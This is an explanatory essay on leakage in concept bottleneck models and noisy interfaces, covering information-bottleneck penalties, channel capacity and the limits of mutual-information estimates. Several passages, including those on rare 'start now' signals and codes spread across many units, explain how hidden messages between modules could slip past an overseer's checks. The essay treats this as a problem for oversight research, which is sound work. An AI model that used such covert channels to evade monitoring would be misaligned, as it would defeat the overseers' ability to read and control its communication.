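A model is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its hidden variables. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that some models become identifiable, up to simple transformations, when each example comes with another observed variable, such as a class label or the time of a recording. The hidden variables must be independent of each other given the observed variable, and their distributions must change enough as its value changes.

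The bird example shows why this helps. Suppose the pictures come from two places. In the first, size and brightness both have variance 1, so the rotated code looks as good as the true one. In the second, birds vary more in size, which has variance 4. The covariance of a and b is now

−0.48 × 4 + 0.48 × 1 = −1.44,

so a and b are no longer independent. Only the true code keeps its dimensions independent in both places, apart from codes that reorder or rescale them.

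On artificial data with known factors, the model of Khemakhem and colleagues came close to recovering the true distribution, while an ordinary model did not. The theory does not determine the order of the dimensions, so someone still has to work out which one represents size. It also allows each dimension to be stretched or bent. *I Don't Need u* (2021) notes that the guarantee also assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and training that finds the best possible solution. The last assumption may be the hardest to meet, given how much the random seed mattered in practice.

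Paired examples can also rule out a rotation. If two pictures differ in only one factor, their true codes differ in one number, while the rotated codes in the table differ in two. A designer who knows that the pictures differ this way can therefore train the network to favour codes in which few numbers change within a pair. Locatello and colleagues named data with known groups or a time order among the most promising directions for research. Neighbouring video frames, for instance, often differ in only a few factors.

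Concept labels also name the dimensions. A unit that outputs *a* can't match a precise record of size, because its correlation with size is only 0.8.

### What a label leaves open

Labelling a unit requires it to encode the labelled concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information, as we saw with soft concept models. If c is the brightness, a unit labelled "large" could output 3 + 0.1c for large birds and −3 + 0.1c for small ones. The sign would be right for practically every bird, but the score would also reveal the brightness exactly. Preventing this requires penalizing the extra information directly.

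A label also does not determine which part of an image the unit responds to. If all the large birds in the training pictures are dark and all the small ones are pale, a unit that measures brightness gets every size label right, but it fails on a large, pale bird or a small, dark one. Raman and colleagues found this kind of dependence with their masking test. The fault can occur even in a unit that sends a single bit, so narrowing the interface does not prevent it.

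### Concept whitening

The freedom to rotate a code can also be useful. Concept whitening, a method that Mahinpei and colleagues tested, first makes a layer's dimensions uncorrelated. They stay uncorrelated under any further rotation, so the method picks the rotation in which example images of each concept give the highest values along that concept's dimension.

Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a network on images of the digits 1 to 6 to decide whether a digit was less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left out the third relevant concept, "is a 3". In most runs, only one of the two dimensions predicted its concept well, so the researchers examined a run in which both did, with AUCs above 0.9. That run also passed all the purity checks proposed by the method's inventors.

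They then trained a separate network to predict the three concepts from one dimension at a time. It could predict any of them from any dimension with over 95% accuracy. Always answering "no" would score only about 83%, because each concept applies to about one image in six.

This was possible partly because each "dimension" is a small grid of numbers. The purity checks reduce the grid to a single value, whereas the separate network received all of it. The last layer of the original network received only an average of each grid, so the 95% describes what another module could extract from the grid, not what this network used for its answer. Even so, a person reading the last layer's weights would have drawn the wrong conclusion, because the dimension for "is a 1" had a weight of 0.874 and the one for "is a 2" had a weight of 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally to the task.

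Another reason is that uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. If x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = x², their correlation is zero, but x determines y and provides 0.92 bits about it. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore suggest minimising the mutual information between dimensions when the concepts themselves are independent. They add that a dimension could still encode several concepts. This happens in the rotated bird code, where the mutual information between a and b is zero but each contains both size and brightness.

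### Right answers from wrong concepts

A model takes a reasoning shortcut when its answers are right but its concepts don't have their intended meanings. This can happen when a designer trains the model only on labels for the final answer, which are much cheaper than labels for concepts, and hopes that the task will force the concepts to have the right meanings.

For example, suppose a model has to say whether two birds are the same colour, and every bird is either black or white. An encoder examines each bird separately and outputs "black" or "white", and a fixed rule compares the two outputs. If the encoder calls every black bird white and every white bird black, all the answers are still correct, so more questions of this kind would never expose the swap. Counting bits wouldn't expose it either, because the interface carries one bit per bird, just as it would with the correct labels. A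 single correctly labelled bird would rule out the swap here, but larger concept sets usually allow many more shortcuts.

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, warn that labels for answers may not stop concepts from deviating radically from their intended meanings. They distinguish four faults:

- Inaccurate concepts don't match their true values.
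- Leaky concepts carry extra information that helps to predict the answer.
- Entangled concepts carry information about each other.
- Impure concepts have correlations that the true concepts lack.

One study tested three types of concept model that learn from the judgements of a vision-language model, which relates images to text, instead of from human labels. In many cases the models gave correct answers from low-quality concepts, and concept accuracy was not strongly related to the other measures of quality. Passing a check for one fault is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of the others.

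In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) try to prevent unwanted reasoning by restricting the connections between concepts and answers. A designer draws a graph of permitted influences, and the network removes every other connection. In their clothing example, the score for "T-shirt" can depend on the concept "tops" but not on concepts about the season. They report that such models can avoid leakage, which they measure as accuracy above the maximum achievable from the true concepts.

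The graph does stop a predictor from using irrelevant concepts, which is how the model in the parity test told odd digits from even ones. It has less control over relevant concepts. For example, "tops" also leads to "pullover" and "shirt", and the main version of the model passes "tops" on as a soft value. The graph determines which answers that value can affect, but the encoder could still make the value slightly higher for T-shirts than for pullovers.

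## Noise and the variational information bottleneck as capacity limits

If the unit for "tops" outputs slightly higher values for T-shirts than for pullovers, the receiver can use that difference only if random noise doesn't hide it. Suppose the unit outputs 2.1 for T-shirts and 1.9 for pullovers, and the network adds a random number with a typical size of 1. A reading of 2.4 is then almost equally likely for either garment. Noise also limits how much information a real number can carry, which would otherwise be unlimited because the number could have any number of digits.

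### The capacity of a noisy number

Suppose a sender outputs a signal S and the receiver gets R = S + E, where the noise E is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance N. The signal's power P is the average of S². The receiver learns

I(S;R) = h(R) − h(R|S)

bits about the signal, where h is the version of entropy for continuous variables. For someone who knows S, only the noise is uncertain, so h(R|S) = h(E). A normal variable with variance v has h = ½ log₂(2πev), and no other variable with that variance has a larger h. Because the noise is independent of the signal, the variance of R is at most P + N. Therefore

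I(S;R) ≤ ½ log₂(2πe(P + N)) − ½ log₂(2πeN) = ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

A normally distributed signal reaches this limit. Shannon published an equivalent formula in 1948. If several units have independent noise, their capacities add.

With N = 1, a signal with a typical size of 1 can carry 0.5 bits per use. This rises to 1.66 bits at a typical size of 3, 3.3 at 10 and 6.6 at 100. Noise alone therefore doesn't limit how much a trained sender can transmit. The sender can multiply its output weights by 100 and the receiver can divide by 100, which makes the noise 100 times smaller relative to the signal.

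Limiting the signal without adding noise doesn't work either, since a 32-bit number can take about two billion values between −1 and 1. A designer has to fix the noise level and restrict the signal, for example with the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With unit noise, such a signal can carry at most half a bit per use.

### Charging for information

Instead of fixing the power and the noise, a designer can let the network choose both and penalise the information it sends. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made this practical for neural networks. They start from the information bottleneck objective,

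maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X),

which rewards the interface Z for information about the label Y and charges for all information about the input X. As in the β-VAE, the network draws Z from a distribution p(z|x) whose mean μ and spread σ the encoder outputs for every unit.

I(X;Z) is the average KL divergence between p(z|x) and p(z), the distribution of Z over all inputs. Computing p(z) would require combining the encoder's outputs for every possible input, so Alemi and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution r(z), usually a standard normal. Since

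log [p(z|x) / r(z)] = log [p(z|x) / p(z)] + log [p(z) / r(z)],

averaging both sides gives

average KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)).

The last term can't be negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the information that passes. A small value guarantees that little gets through, but the amount can be small even when the value is large.

A similar argument shows that good label predictions give a lower bound on I(Z;Y). The training loss is then

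average [−log q(y|z) + β KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))],

where q is the predictor and the second term is the β-VAE's penalty. For a single unit and a standard normal r, the penalty is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats,

where one nat is 1.44 bits. The μ² term makes a stronger signal more expensive, and the −ln σ² term makes quieter noise more expensive, so the network can't escape the charge by either route.

When the signal is normally distributed and P + N = 1, the average penalty equals the capacity formula exactly. With N = 0.1 and P = 0.9, both equal 1.66 bits. In other cases the bound can be loose. A unit that sends +3 or −3 with noise of variance 1 conveys at most one bit, but its penalty is 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits.

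### Forty-five bits per photograph

Alemi and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They passed features from an existing network through a layer of 1,024 noisy units. Without the penalty (β = 0), this layer carried more than 10,000 bits per photograph, and the model classified 78.87% of photographs correctly. With β = 0.01, it carried about 45 bits and accuracy rose to 80.12%.

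The model with the penalty was also harder to fool. The researchers altered photographs so that each model would classify them as soccer balls. The attack worked on every photograph for the two ordinary networks, but on only 17 of 30 for the model with the penalty, where it also required much larger changes. This suggests that the bottleneck blocked many of the details that such attacks exploit.

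Still, naming one of 1,000 classes takes only about 10 bits, and identifying one photograph among a million takes about 20, so 45 bits can hold the class label and much else that the task doesn't require. On handwritten digits, the best results came at roughly 10 to 100 bits, although identifying one of ten classes takes only about 3.3. A designer who chooses β for accuracy will therefore tend to leave spare capacity.

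### Average cost and rare messages

The penalty is an average over inputs, so it permits a message with a large penalty if the message is rare enough. Suppose a unit follows the standard normal r for 999 inputs in 1,000, which adds no penalty, and shifts its mean to 10 for the remaining one. The shift adds 50 nats, or 72 bits, on that input, but only 0.07 bits on average. The receiver can reliably detect the shift by checking whether the value exceeds 5, because a standard normal variable does so only about once in 3.5 million draws.

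The limit on P in the capacity formula has the same weakness because it is also an average. For an overseer worried about coordination between modules, a rare signal such as "start now" could matter more than everything else the interface carries.

A limit on every message is stricter than a limit on the average. Rounding a unit's output to one of two values sets such a limit. A tanh function followed by fixed noise comes close, because the two most distinct signals, −1 and 1, are only 2 apart. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a receiver trying to tell them apart from one reading is wrong 16% of the time.

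### Minimal concept bottleneck models

The variational bottleneck charges for all information about the input, including the information a labelled unit is supposed to carry. For their minimal concept bottleneck models (MCBMs), Almudévar and colleagues changed the penalty to charge only for the excess, I(Z_j;X|C_j). They replaced r(z) with a distribution that depends on the true concept. Its mean is +3 for a yes and −3 for a no, and its variance is 1. The encoder's own noise also has a fixed variance of 1. The loss is

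label loss + β × (sum of concept losses) + γ × (sum over units of KL(p(z_j|x) ‖ q(z_j|c_j))),

where q(z_j|c_j) is the new target distribution. As the two variances are equal, each KL term reduces to ½(f_j(x) − t_j)², where f_j(x) is the encoder's output before noise and t_j is +3 or −3. Training simply pulls each output towards its target. The algebra from the previous derivation, with the concept held fixed, shows that this penalty is an upper bound on the excess information.

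The noise alone would not be enough to prevent leakage. Signals of +3 and −3 have a power of 9, and with that power and noise of variance 1, each unit could carry ½ log₂ 10 ≈ 1.66 bits if the encoder also used other values. A yes-or-no concept needs at most 1 bit. Across 112 units, the spare capacity is about 74 bits, and only the penalty discourages the encoder from using it.

For example, the unit for "black wings" might output 2.5 for crows and 3.5 for ravens. If the two birds are equally common, the unit leaks at most 0.16 bits about which bird it is, and the penalty is 0.18 bits. Training will preserve the leak only if it reduces the label loss by more than γ times the penalty.

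Uncertain concepts remain soft under the penalty, however. If the encoder assigns probability p to a concept being present, the output with the lowest expected penalty is 6p − 3, a linear function of the soft value p. Probabilities of 0.93 and 0.97 become 2.58 and 2.82. The noise does help here, because a difference this small gives the receiver only about 0.01 bits.

### Leftover information

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues chose a feature F of the image that was not on the concept list and calculated the uncertainty reduction ratio,

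URR = [H(F|C) − H(F|C,Z)] / H(F).

The score is the share of the uncertainty about F that the units Z remove once the true concepts C are known. It was estimated with two classifiers, one predicting F from the concepts and the other from the concepts and the units together, so its accuracy depends on how good those classifiers are.

One test used MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects. The task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts included its colour and size. They did not include its horizontal position, but the researchers had selected the images so that the concepts and this position together determined the shape. For CIFAR-10 and the bird photographs, the omitted features were other attributes from the same lists as the concepts. The table also includes two hard models, the autoregressive design of Havasi and colleagues and a stochastic CBM, both of which model how concepts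 depend on each other.

| Model | MPI3D: URR | MPI3D: accuracy | CIFAR-10: URR | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Birds: URR | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2% | 100.0% | 27.2% | 73.1% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 68.9% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
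| Hard, stochastic | 24.3% | 24.2% | 18.3% | 62.3% | 3.6% | 73.5% |
| MCBM, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| MCBM, medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| MCBM, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the strongest penalty removed all measurable leftover information, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The hard models scored about the same, so the listed concepts seem to support at most roughly 25% accuracy, and the CBM's other 75 percentage points came from leakage.

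Weaker penalties can still allow enough leakage to affect accuracy. On Shapes3D, a similar image dataset, the low penalty setting cut the URR from 18.1% to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%, while models limited to the concepts reached about 30%. The units must still have carried nearly all the information the task required, although the URR barely reflected it.

Information with no bearing on the label was easier to remove. The CBM's units revealed two such factors, an object's vertical position on MPI3D (a URR of 7.4%) and its orientation on Shapes3D (20.6%). All three penalty settings reduced both figures to zero. Sending such information increases the penalty without lowering the label loss, so training discourages it. The conditions for benign leakage don't limit this kind of information, so combining them with a penalty like this one could be useful.

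On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty lowered the URR only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues say that removing all the excess information remains difficult on highly varied images, perhaps because it depends on how capable the encoder is. The penalty was also weaker on CIFAR-10, with γ between 0.1 and 0.5, compared with 1 to 5 on MPI3D. Another likely reason is that the encoder predicted only 85% of the CIFAR-10 concepts correctly, compared with 100% on MPI3D. When an encoder can't determine a concept, it sends a wrong or uncertain value, and which values are wrong or uncertain depends on the image. Even with rounded outputs, a 15% error rate would allow about 0.6 bits of excess information per unit, or 39 bits across the 64 concepts.

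The hard models seem to leak as much as the CBM because the researchers measured all models at Z, before rounding. The hard models' predictors received only the rounded values, which explains their low accuracy on MPI3D. The autoregressive model's URR of 28.2% therefore measures what another module could extract by reading Z directly, not what passed through the rounded interface. In a modular design, rounding reduces leakage only into the modules that receive the rounded values.

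The penalty also improved interventions. When people corrected only some of the concepts, MCBMs with low and medium γ clearly outperformed the hard models on most of the datasets where the concepts were informative and models leaked. Choosing γ remains difficult because calculating the URR for a feature requires labels for it.

### Penalising the whole concept layer

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, instead penalise all the information the concept layer carries about the input, including what the concepts require. One version of their method estimates this information from random samples during training, and another replaces it with a simpler bound. They added both to six kinds of concept model.

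They measured leakage with the oracle impurity score, which compares how well each unit predicts the other concepts with how well the true concept values predict them. A score of zero means no difference. The table gives results on the bird photographs for the version that estimates the information directly.

| Model | Species correct, without and with penalty | Impurity score, without and with penalty |
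|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% → 72.6% | 4.7 → 2.0 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% → 69.1% | 3.8 → 3.7 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 76.1% → 77.4% | 3.9 → 2.7 |
| Concept embeddings trained for interventions | 75.9% → 77.3% | 8.7 → 6.1 |

Both accuracy and impurity improved, but this doesn't establish a limit on capacity. When Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information flow, the soft joint model carried more information about the input with the penalty than without it, although the penalty was meant to reduce that information. They argue that the ordinary model had thrown away useful features and that the penalised one kept what the task needed, which may explain its better accuracy. In the embedding model, the penalty did reduce the information carried about the input.

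The penalty weight β also made little difference. As it rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the soft joint model's species accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%. The network learns its noise level in this method, so an overseer can't calculate the capacity from the architecture, as one could with fixed noise and a bounded signal.

### Noise between robot modules

*MeMo* (Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses noise to make parts of a robot's controller reusable. A "boss" network observes the whole robot and sends a list of numbers to each module, which controls a part such as a leg and also observes its own joints. A module that needs detailed instructions for every joint is of little use on a new robot. The researchers found a one-number interface too hard to train, so they kept a wide one and added noise with a variance of 1 to each number.

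The boss B and a module W learn to imitate an expert controller F by minimising

average (W(B(s) + η) − F(s))²,

where s is the robot's state and η is the noise. This loss is roughly the imitation error plus the average squared change that the noise causes in the module's output. Training therefore favours modules that respond to only a few broad features of the signal. On a six-legged robot, the researchers measured how strongly each direction of the signal affected the joints. Without noise, most directions had similar effects. With noise, a few had much larger effects than the rest.

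Modules trained this way helped a 12-legged robot learn to walk with about half the training that the best alternative needed. In another test, the researchers froze the modules and trained a new high-level controller for the original robot. The controller learned faster with noise-trained modules than with modules trained with a penalty on the size of the signal. The penalty limits the signal's power without adding noise, so this result fits the argument that keeping a signal small isn't enough to limit the information it carries. However, the test measured learning speed, not information.

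The interface is narrow in practice, although its capacity is not small. On the walking robots, each module receives 128 noisy numbers. The boss uses tanh units, and if its last layer does too, each number can carry up to half a bit, for a total of up to 64 bits per module at every time step.

### Noise between agents

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to communicate in single bits. During training, the sender outputs a real number, the channel adds noise, and the result passes through a sigmoid. This lets error signals flow back from the receiver to the sender. After training, the channel instead rounds the sender's number to 0 or 1.

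In one task, noise with a standard deviation of 2 was essential to success. Without it, the senders' outputs clustered in the middle of the range, where rounding destroys most of the differences between them. Adding the noise split the outputs into two groups far from the middle, where noise barely changes the sigmoid's output. Foerster and colleagues estimate that a receiver can reliably distinguish only two values when the standard deviation is above 2.

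This limit is practical, not theoretical. The sigmoid is invertible and comes after the noise, so in exact arithmetic it removes no information and doesn't limit the sender's power. A bound on the signal limits that power only if it comes before the noise.

The amount of noise needed also depended on the task. When extra bits didn't raise the reward, a little noise was enough to make the senders use two clear values. The same amount may not work when the agents would benefit from sending more bits.

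### Switching off the noise

A network trained with noise often works just as well without it. When Alemi and colleagues set every σ to zero in their tests with altered digits, they saw no noticeable difference. An engineer might reasonably do the same to get repeatable answers, but the receiver then gets the exact means, and the calculated limit no longer applies. The existing receiver may ignore small differences in the means, though one that continues to train could learn to use them.

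In its standard pipeline, MeMo describes noise only for the stage in which modules learn by imitation. When the designer later freezes the modules, their insensitivity to small changes still offers some protection. On new terrain, however, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues retrained the boss and modules together, so both could adapt to a cleaner channel.

Agents that send discrete messages avoid this problem because the finite set of possible messages still limits capacity when the noise stops. Foerster and colleagues' agents replace the noise with rounding after training. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021), agents train with noise and then send only the symbol with the highest score.

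### Using the channel again

A receiver with memory can combine information from many uses of a channel. Foerster and colleagues gave two agents one handwritten digit each and rewarded them for naming the other's digit at the end of the game. Identifying a digit takes 3.3 bits, but each message carried only one bit. The agents learned to spread a binary code for the digit over four messages.

Averaging repeated readings has a similar effect. Alemi and colleagues usually drew 12 noisy samples for each image and averaged the predictions. A receiver that averaged the samples themselves would reduce the noise variance by a factor of 12. For a unit with a power of 9 and unit noise, this would raise the limit from 1.66 to 3.4 bits. In MeMo's walking tasks, an episode lasts up to 128 steps, so 64 bits per step would total at most 8,192 bits for each module.

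### Codes that make use of a weak signal

A signal too weak to read from a single use of a channel can also carry a message if it is repeated. Suppose a sender adds either +0.1 or −0.1 to a channel with unit noise. One reading reveals almost nothing about which value was sent. But if the sender repeats the same value 1,000 times, averaging the readings reduces the noise to about 0.03, and the receiver identifies the sign correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

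Repetition is an inefficient code. The capacity formula gives ½ log₂ 1.01 ≈ 0.007 bits per use, or 7.2 bits over 1,000 uses, which is nearly enough to identify one of 200 bird species. Shannon proved that error-correcting codes can get arbitrarily close to this limit, with arbitrarily few errors, if the messages are long enough. Such codes spread each part of a message over many uses so that the receiver can correct the errors caused by noise.

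The uses can also happen at the same time. A sender can spread a code across hundreds of units in one layer, each of which would pass a check for hidden information on its own. Requiring individual signals to be hard to distinguish, as in the estimate for Foerster's agents, therefore doesn't bound what the whole interface can carry. A designer has to add up the capacity of all the units and multiply it by the number of uses the receiver can retain.

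## Measuring leakage: the limits of mutual information estimates

The capacity of a noisy channel follows from quantities the designer sets, such as the size of the noise. Most concept models have no such noise, so researchers have to estimate the leakage from examples. Better software can solve only some of the problems with these estimates.

### Infinite information without noise

Suppose a unit computes its output Z from a photograph X without noise, and both X and Z are continuous. X then determines Z exactly, so I(X;Z) equals the entropy of Z. A number with unlimited digits has infinite entropy, so the mutual information is typically infinite. This holds whether the unit's weights are random or well trained.

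Sorting the outputs into bins gives a finite estimate, but the estimate depends on the number of bins. If Z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same network gives 3.3 bits with ten bins, 10 bits with a thousand and 20 bits with a million. With a finite collection of photographs, the estimate stops rising once each photograph has its own bin. For the 11,788 bird photographs, this limit is log₂ 11,788, or 13.5 bits, which depends only on the size of the collection.

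Changes in the estimate during training can mislead in the same way. If training pushes a tanh unit's outputs towards −1 and 1, an estimate with wide bins falls towards one bit, even though the exact outputs may still differ for every photograph. Adding noise only for the measurement makes the mutual information finite, but the result then describes a noisier network than the one in use.

Most leakage scores avoid the problem by measuring information about the label Y. I(Z;Y) can't exceed the label's entropy, which is at most 7.6 bits for 200 species.

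### What a million samples can certify

An estimate is more useful if it comes with a guarantee, such as "at least 30 bits pass through, with 99% confidence". McAllester and Stratos proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020) that a method that makes no assumptions about the distribution can certify only a small lower bound, at most on the order of log N from N samples.

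Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. Suppose that an overseer records 1,000 messages and no two are alike. A sender that picks uniformly at random from 50 million messages would produce this result 99% of the time, and its entropy is only 25.6 bits. A method that reported a lower bound above 25.6 bits whenever it saw 1,000 different messages would therefore be wrong 99% of the time for this sender.

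McAllester and Stratos put the ceiling on the entropy that can be certified from N samples at ln(2kN²) nats, where k depends on the confidence level. For a million samples, this is a little over 40 bits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a lower ceiling of ln N nats for bounds on the KL divergence computed from N samples of each of two distributions. This ceiling applies to mutual information because mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent. Under this ceiling, a million samples are enough to certify about 20 bits, and each further bit requires twice as many samples.

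At that rate, certifying the 45 bits per photograph that Alemi and colleagues reported for ImageNet would take about 35 trillion samples. But the theorem covers only methods that assume nothing about the data's distribution. Alemi and colleagues knew the distribution of the noise in their network, so they could calculate their figure, which is an upper bound.

A popular estimator called InfoNCE has a similar ceiling built in. A trained reader receives one message and K photographs, one of which produced the message, and gives each photograph a probability of being the right one. The estimate is

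log₂ K + average log₂ (probability given to the right photograph).

With K photographs, the estimate can't exceed log₂ K bits, because no probability exceeds 1. For 1,024 photographs the limit is 10 bits, so a reader that always finds the right one scores 10 bits whether the message contains 10 bits or 10,000. Practical estimators may fall well short of such limits, and *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) calls the existing sample-based ones brittle.

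### Why a safety claim needs an upper bound

A lower bound on mutual information can prove that an interface leaks, but an overseer needs an upper bound to rule out a hidden plan, and a search that finds nothing doesn't provide one. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* uses encryption to illustrate this. Encrypting a sentence doesn't change its mutual information with the sentiment it expresses, but it makes the sentiment much harder for a model to predict. A tester who trained a model on the encrypted sentences might well conclude that they contained no information about sentiment.

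Samples can give an upper bound when both variables have a limited number of values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) calculates how many samples are enough:

n = (2/ε²) ln[(2^(M_x M_y) − 2)/α],

where M_x and M_y are the numbers of possible values, 1 − α is the confidence level, and ε is the total difference allowed between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities. The table applies this formula to the bird example, with ε = 0.01 and 99% confidence.

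| Variables | Pairs of values | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no unit and one yes/no secret | 4 | 145,000 |
| One unit with ten levels and the species | 2,000 | 28 million |
| All 112 yes/no units together and the species | about 10^36 | over 10^40 |

Testing one unit for one secret is practical, but the tester must know which secret to look for and have its true value for every sample. Testing units separately also misses information that only a combination of them reveals. A useful upper bound for a whole interface therefore has to come from its design, through a limited number of messages or a known amount of noise.

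### Information that a given reader can use

If mutual information counts bits that no realistic receiver could extract, it may be the wrong quantity. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, propose counting only what a chosen class V of readers can extract. The class might be all weighted sums followed by a sigmoid, or all networks of a certain size. The usable information that Z provides about Y is

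I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

Here H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average value of −log₂(probability assigned to the true Y) that any reader in the class can achieve with Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest achievable without Z. If the class contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose two units each send a random yes or no, and the secret is whether they differ. Together they determine the secret, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a reader that can only weight the two values and add them can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, so the usable information for this class of readers is 0 bits. A network with a hidden layer can compare the two values and recover the whole bit. If it passes the result on as a single number, the simpler reader can use it too.

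Processing can therefore create usable information, which violates the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues consider this a strength because it fits the way deep networks extract increasingly informative features layer by layer. It also makes a low value of usable information at the interface weak evidence of what a more capable module further on could recover.

Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information because the tester only has to train readers from the chosen class. *Ordered V-information Growth* points out that the estimates still tend to be too high, even for simple readers such as shallow networks. It proposes repeating the measurement on pairs whose members are unrelated and subtracting the result. If a reader seems to extract 0.30 bits from real pairs and 0.08 from unrelated ones, the corrected estimate is 0.22 bits. With more complex readers, the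 corrected estimate can be too low. Denamganaï's floor, which used descriptions of unrelated conversations, served a similar purpose to this correction.

Usable information is the right measure of leakage when the receiver is known and won't change, as with a frozen predictor. It can also measure legibility, by comparing what the receiver can use with what a person can use. For example, a predictor may distinguish two soft values that a person would read as the same confident "no". The difference between the two amounts is the part of the message that a human overseer can't read.

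The amount of information that a tester's chosen class of readers can recover is the wrong quantity to measure if the receiver may keep learning, or if it shares a convention with the sender that those readers lack. CycleGAN's return network trained with the sender throughout, and a smaller network trained on fewer maps might have recovered much less of the photographs. To be safe, a tester has to choose a class at least as capable as any module that will receive the messages.

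### Scores for concept models

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* estimates I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that the soft concepts Ĉ add about the label Y once the true concepts C are known. It trains one classifier to predict the label from C and another to predict it from both C and Ĉ. The estimate is the first classifier's average loss minus the second's, so in practice it measures the added information that this kind of classifier can use.

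To check the method, the researchers generated artificial data in which they controlled how many input features could leak into the soft concepts. The estimates generally fell as they reduced that number. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the most reliable results of the three types of classifier they tried.

Some estimates were negative, although true mutual information cannot be. The researchers attributed this to noise and limitations of the implementation. Another contributing factor may be that a classifier's expected loss is never below the true entropy, so both terms in the estimate tend to be too high. Subtracting the second term from the first overestimates the leakage if the first has the larger error and underestimates it if the second does, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

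Parisini and colleagues define two scores that compare each learned concept ĉ with its true version c. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i;y) − I(c_i;y)] / H(y)),

and the interconcept leakage (ICL) of concepts i and j is

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i;ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i;c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

A model's score is the average over all concepts or pairs. If the true value of "black wings" gives 1 bit about the species and the soft value gives 2 bits, the CTL for that concept is (2 − 1)/7.6 = 0.13.

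Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities from the distances between neighbouring data points. The bias of such estimates depends on the number of dimensions, so they don't compute CTL for the vectors of concept embedding models, because that would mean subtracting an estimate for a single yes/no value from one for a whole vector. Computing a score from the concept probabilities instead can be misleading. When they trained these models with more weight on the concepts, leakage disappeared from the probabilities, but the vectors contained more information about other concepts.

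ICL also has a theoretical weakness. It compares two continuous outputs, so the problem of infinite information returns, and ICL's value may depend on how finely the estimator resolves small differences.

The scores did detect leakage that accuracy missed. On images of simple 3D shapes, two soft models predicted every concept and label correctly. After all concepts were corrected, one still matched a predictor trained on the true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The second model had higher CTL and ICL.

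Parisini and colleagues then tested how well their scores predicted this shortfall on six datasets, compared with the oracle impurity score, which Galliamov and colleagues also used. CTL's correlation with the shortfall (0.54 to 0.84) was stronger than the impurity score's on all six datasets, although on one it narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. ICL's correlation was stronger than the impurity score's on only three.

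They also criticize the impurity score for varying considerably between evaluations, because it depends on small networks that start from random weights. The score was also well above zero for hard models, sometimes as high as for soft models that leaked heavily. The improvements that Galliamov and colleagues reported are therefore weaker evidence of reduced leakage. A related measure, the niche impurity score, is meant to detect information spread over a group of units. It was even higher for hard models, and it tended to fall as leakage rose.

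CTL examines one unit at a time, so it misses information that units reveal only in combination. It would give 0 for the two units that reveal a secret only by differing, and it would understate the leak in the model of Mahinpei and colleagues, where neither unit alone revealed much about the missing concept.

Averaging can also hide a large leak. Suppose 111 of the 112 bird units are clean and one encodes the full name of the species. That unit's CTL is about 0.87, but the model's average is 0.008. A unit can even score 0 while encoding the wrong content. If the "black wings" unit encodes the bird's size instead, and size is equally informative about the species, the subtraction gives 0.

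Parisini and colleagues also used their scores to look for causes of leakage, and one was a predictor too simple for its task. They changed the tasks so that the answer was no longer a linear function of the concepts, but kept a linear predictor. Leakage rose in seven of nine cases, and a heavier weight on the concepts generally didn't prevent it. The encoder had apparently done part of the calculation and passed on the result through the concept values. Choosing a linear predictor so that its decisions are easier to follow may therefore make the concepts less trustworthy.

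### How benchmarks rank the models

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured CTL for six concept models on three sets of photographs. The three hard models leaked almost nothing, while the soft ones leaked more, especially where the concepts carried little information about the class.

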